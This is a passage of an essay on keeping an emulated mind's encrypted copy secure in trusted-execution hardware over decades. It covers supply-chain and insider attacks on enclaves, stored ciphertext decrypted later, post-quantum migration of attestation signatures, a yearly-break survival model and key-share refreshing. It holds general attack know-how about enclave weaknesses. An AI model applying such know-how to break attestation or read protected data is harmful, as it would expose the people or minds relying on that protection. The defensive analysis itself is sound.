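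De Meulemeester and colleagues write that the ways an attacker could get at the hardware include legal compulsion, data-centre insiders and tampering in the supply chain. Someone could fit an interposer or swap in altered memory modules while a server was in transit. An honest host might then run a compromised machine without knowing. Servers wear out and need spare parts, so this risk would recur many times over fifty years.

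Firmware support ends much sooner. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists which flaws affect each generation of processors, but that helps Ada only while Intel still investigates and fixes flaws in the generation being used. The copy would have to move to newer hardware every few years, and each move would require another attestation and leave another encrypted file with a former host.

### A file that can wait

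The host has had the encrypted copy since before the transfer and can keep it indefinitely. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Many secrets lose their value over time, as a stolen card number does when the card expires. But a mind decrypted in 2070 would wake up as it was on the day of the transfer, and it could suffer as much then as now.

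Revocation doesn't help with this. If AMD revokes a server's certificate, Ada will send nothing more to that server, but the host still has everything she sent before.

The weakest part of what the host has stored is probably the short message that carried *K*. Ada would encrypt the mind itself with a symmetric cipher such as AES-256, which encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. Even a quantum computer, using the best general method known, would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find a 256-bit key. But she encrypted *K* with *pk*<sub>E</sub>. If *pk*<sub>E</sub> is an ordinary RSA or elliptic-curve key, the host could use a large quantum computer or a new mathematical method to calculate *sk*<sub>E</sub> from it, even though the loader erased *sk*<sub>E</sub> long ago. The copy's saves have the same weakness, because the trustee's public key protects them.

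Ada can guard against this by combining two methods. She and the loader agree on one secret, *k*<sub>1</sub>, by an elliptic-curve method and another, *k*<sub>2</sub>, by a post-quantum method, meaning one designed to resist quantum computers. She then encrypts *K* with

H(*k*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *k*<sub>2</sub>)

The host would have to break both methods to open the message. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) recommends such combinations for internet connections. Ada has to use one from the first transfer, because she can't change a message the host has already recorded.

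### Signatures that age

A broken signature scheme does damage only from the day somebody breaks it. If a thief learned to forge signatures in 2050, a transfer Ada checked in 2030 would still have gone to a genuine enclave. But she could no longer trust new attestation reports, and if the scheme also protected firmware, the host might sign its own firmware and load it beneath the copy.

AMD's chips sign their reports with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves, and Intel specifies ECDSA formats for TDX and SGX. The public key in ECDSA is a fixed point on a curve, added to itself *d* times, where *d* is the secret key. A computer can do this quickly even when *d* has 77 digits, but no one has published a practical way to work back from the public key to *d*. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm Peter Shor devised in 1994.

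*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) compares possible replacements. ML-DSA, which relies on problems about grids of points called lattices, offers a balance of speed and security, but programmers have to implement it carefully to prevent side-channel leaks. Other schemes rely only on hash functions. The simplest resembles Christiano's devices that reveal one secret of two:

1. For each bit of a message's hash, the signer chooses two random secrets and publishes the hashes of both.
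2. To sign, the signer reveals one secret per bit, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
3. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the published ones.

Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, so practical versions collect many sets in a hash tree. Stern (2026) lists the NSA's choices as two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware and ML-DSA for signatures in general. That division makes sense, since a chip maker signs firmware rarely and can track which sets it has used, while a chip may have to sign reports all day.

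Post-quantum signatures can be slow or large. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a protocol for industrial controllers, uses fewer of them by linking successive reports with hashes and signing only at intervals. Ada would hardly need this, because a server can easily handle one report an hour.

The larger problem is that the replacements are arriving slowly. MITRE, a research organisation, found that post-quantum key exchange was already shipping while signatures lagged (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). Intel's *post quantum cryptography readiness* emphasises the root of trust and firmware integrity. In a security report, Intel (2026) describes its memory encryption and microcode authentication as ready for quantum computers, but neither replaces the ECDSA signature on a TDX report.

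Updates also won't replace some of the older cryptography. According to gHale, the NSA warns that a hardware root of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the machine. Ada should therefore ask which algorithms are fixed in the hardware before her copy starts running on it.

### The announcement of December 5, 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider these weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies nevertheless brought their own move to those standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

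They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the announcement gives no reason to conclude that attestation is affected. Outsiders have guessed at the details from an NSA advisory published three days earlier. Valsorda thinks its wording points to 256-bit elliptic curves, and Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, mentions a source who said that one such curve was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that earlier NSA guidance already preferred the larger curves, so the wording would probably be the same without a new attack. Elliptic-curve signatures can use curves of various sizes, and none of these readings shows whether any particular enclave is affected.

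The companies explain that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Whichever algorithms are involved, a message that carried *K* could likewise be readable in principle from the day Ada sent it, long before anybody knew how to read it.

Changing to newer cryptography has its own risk. Schneier notes that researchers have studied post-quantum schemes for less time, which could make them more vulnerable to analysis by AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's recent research and remains confident in its own standards. Nobody can be sure whether the older or newer schemes will stay secure longer, which is another reason for Ada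 to protect *K* with both.

### A simple model of survival

Suppose that in every year there is the same chance *p* that someone breaks into the copy's enclave, and that the years are independent. The chance of *T* safe years is then

(1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>

| Yearly chance of a break, *p* | 10 safe years | 50 safe years | 100 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent | 0.6 percent |
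| 1 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent | 37 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent |

A 5 percent yearly risk that the protection fails might be tolerable for a hospital that rents a server for two years, but a mind that stayed for 50 years would almost certainly lose its protection at some point.

The attack record doesn't give a value for *p*. Researchers have recently found new breaks nearly every year; in 2026 alone, StackWarp, Fabricked, Mior and Skyfall all affected AMD's processors. But a break harms the copy only if someone with the right access uses it before the host installs a repair or the copy leaves. If a usable break appeared every year and somebody had a one in 20 chance of using it on the copy, *p* would be 5 percent. Lowering *p* to 0.1 percent would require cutting that chance to one in a thousand, which depends more on the host and the building than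 on the chip.

The risk would also change as the chip aged. Suppose *p* is 1 percent during seven years of firmware support and 10 percent afterwards. A copy that stayed on the same chip for 50 years would have about a 1 percent chance of remaining safe. If it moved to a new chip every seven years, the chance would be 61 percent, not counting any risk the moves added.

Ada doesn't know *p*, either. If she thinks 5 percent and 0.1 percent are equally likely, her chance of 50 safe years is the average of the two results, about 51 percent. Twenty years without a break would raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 73 percent, but only if she would have noticed a break. She wouldn't notice one if the host read the copy secretly.

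### Flaws that every chip shares

In the model, each year is a separate draw, but ten servers with the same chip design do not give Ada ten independent chances. Their chips have the same circuits and usually the same firmware, so an attack that works on one generally works on all of them.

This matters whenever one enclave is meant to protect against another's failure. Suppose two trustees each keep part of the key that unlocks the copy's saves, divided as *K* was, so that a thief needs both parts. Each trustee's enclave has a 5 percent chance of a break in any year. If both enclaves have the same design and a flaw always exposes both, the second adds no protection. With two makers and independent flaws, the chance of losing both parts in the same year falls to 0.25 percent.

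That second figure is misleading over a long period, because a thief who gets one part in the third year can keep it and wait for the other. The trustees can prevent this by changing the parts regularly. They agree on a random number *R*, replace *S*<sub>1</sub> with *S*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *R* and *S*<sub>2</sub> with *S*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *R*, and erase the old parts. The two new parts still combine to give the same key, because the two *R*s cancel, but an old part and a new one do not.

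| How the trustees keep the two parts | Chance that a thief gets both within 50 years |
|---|---|
| One design, with flaws that expose both | 92 percent |
| Two makers, parts never changed | 85 percent |
| Two makers, parts changed every year | 12 percent |

Parts from different makers can still fail from a shared cause. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD because both companies' memory encryption repeats ciphertexts. A general break of ECDSA would affect both, and an order from the American government might too. If such shared causes had a 1 percent chance of exposing both parts in any year, the last figure would rise from 12 percent to more than 39 percent, and Ada could not bring it below that by adding more makers.

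Running the mind on several makers' chips would make its secrets less safe. If a complete, readable copy ran on each of three makers' chips, a thief would need to break only one, and the yearly chance of a break would rise from 5 to 14 percent. Ada should use several makers for stored keys, verifiers and the group of machines that records the copy's latest state, where an attacker has to defeat more than one maker's protections.

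### Whether attack or defence gains in the long run

Defenders have better prospects with software. A fix to a program can last, and a program that stops growing may eventually have no serious flaws left. Christiano expected secure software for a mind's virtual environment to become feasible in the long run, though he acknowledged that a mistaken assumption or enormous future computers might break the cryptography protecting it.

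Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system has some property, supports this expectation. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) applies it to forged attestation reports. Such proofs rest on assumptions, for instance that only the chip has its signing key. If a thief reads the key from the memory bus, the proof remains valid but no longer applies to that machine. The proofs are still useful because they make clear exactly which assumptions need defending.

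Open designs would let more people look for mistakes before a chip maker built them into silicon. Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects the root seed. If AMD had published some, an outside reader might have noticed the unprotected fuses before Milan went on sale. But publishing a design does not prove that the chip in the host's server follows it.

Simpler parts are easier to verify, seal and replace. Christiano's signing device needs little more than a key, a counter and a signature scheme, whereas a server processor has billions of transistors. But a small device can protect only a mind's timeline, not the petabyte of memory the mind runs in.

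Attackers gain most from having the hardware. A host can buy ten identical chips, destroy nine while practising an attack, and then use it on the tenth, which runs the copy. The host's instruments will also improve over the years while the chip stays the same. The search for flaws is also becoming automated. Shen and Qin began by going through AMD's old security bulletins, most of which lacked the details needed for an attack, and worked out by hand how to exploit one flaw. An AI system might do the same for every bulletin from every chipmaker.

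Defenders can use the same tools. An industry letter from August 2026, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), predicts more numerous and more complicated attacks but describes a "defenders' window" for repairing weaknesses that have built up over years. Defenders can use that time to repair software and improve chips that have not yet been made. This will do little to protect a copy that is still on a 2027 chip in 2047, and nothing to protect a message that a host recorded in 2027. In the long run, the better-protected minds will therefore probably be those that can keep moving to new hardware and whose earlier messages used cryptography that has not been broken.

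Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the safety of brain emulation for society depends largely on computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe, they argue, if owners can keep control of their computing power, but more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily take it. In their view, publishing the technology would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively think the first case is more likely, and so lean towards open research.

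Openness also puts an individual mind at greater risk if the defences fail, because anyone who stole its file could obtain the software needed to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg also think it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The first emulations might not share that preference, since they would have to run on the least mature enclaves, and attackers would have the longest time to break the encryption on their files.
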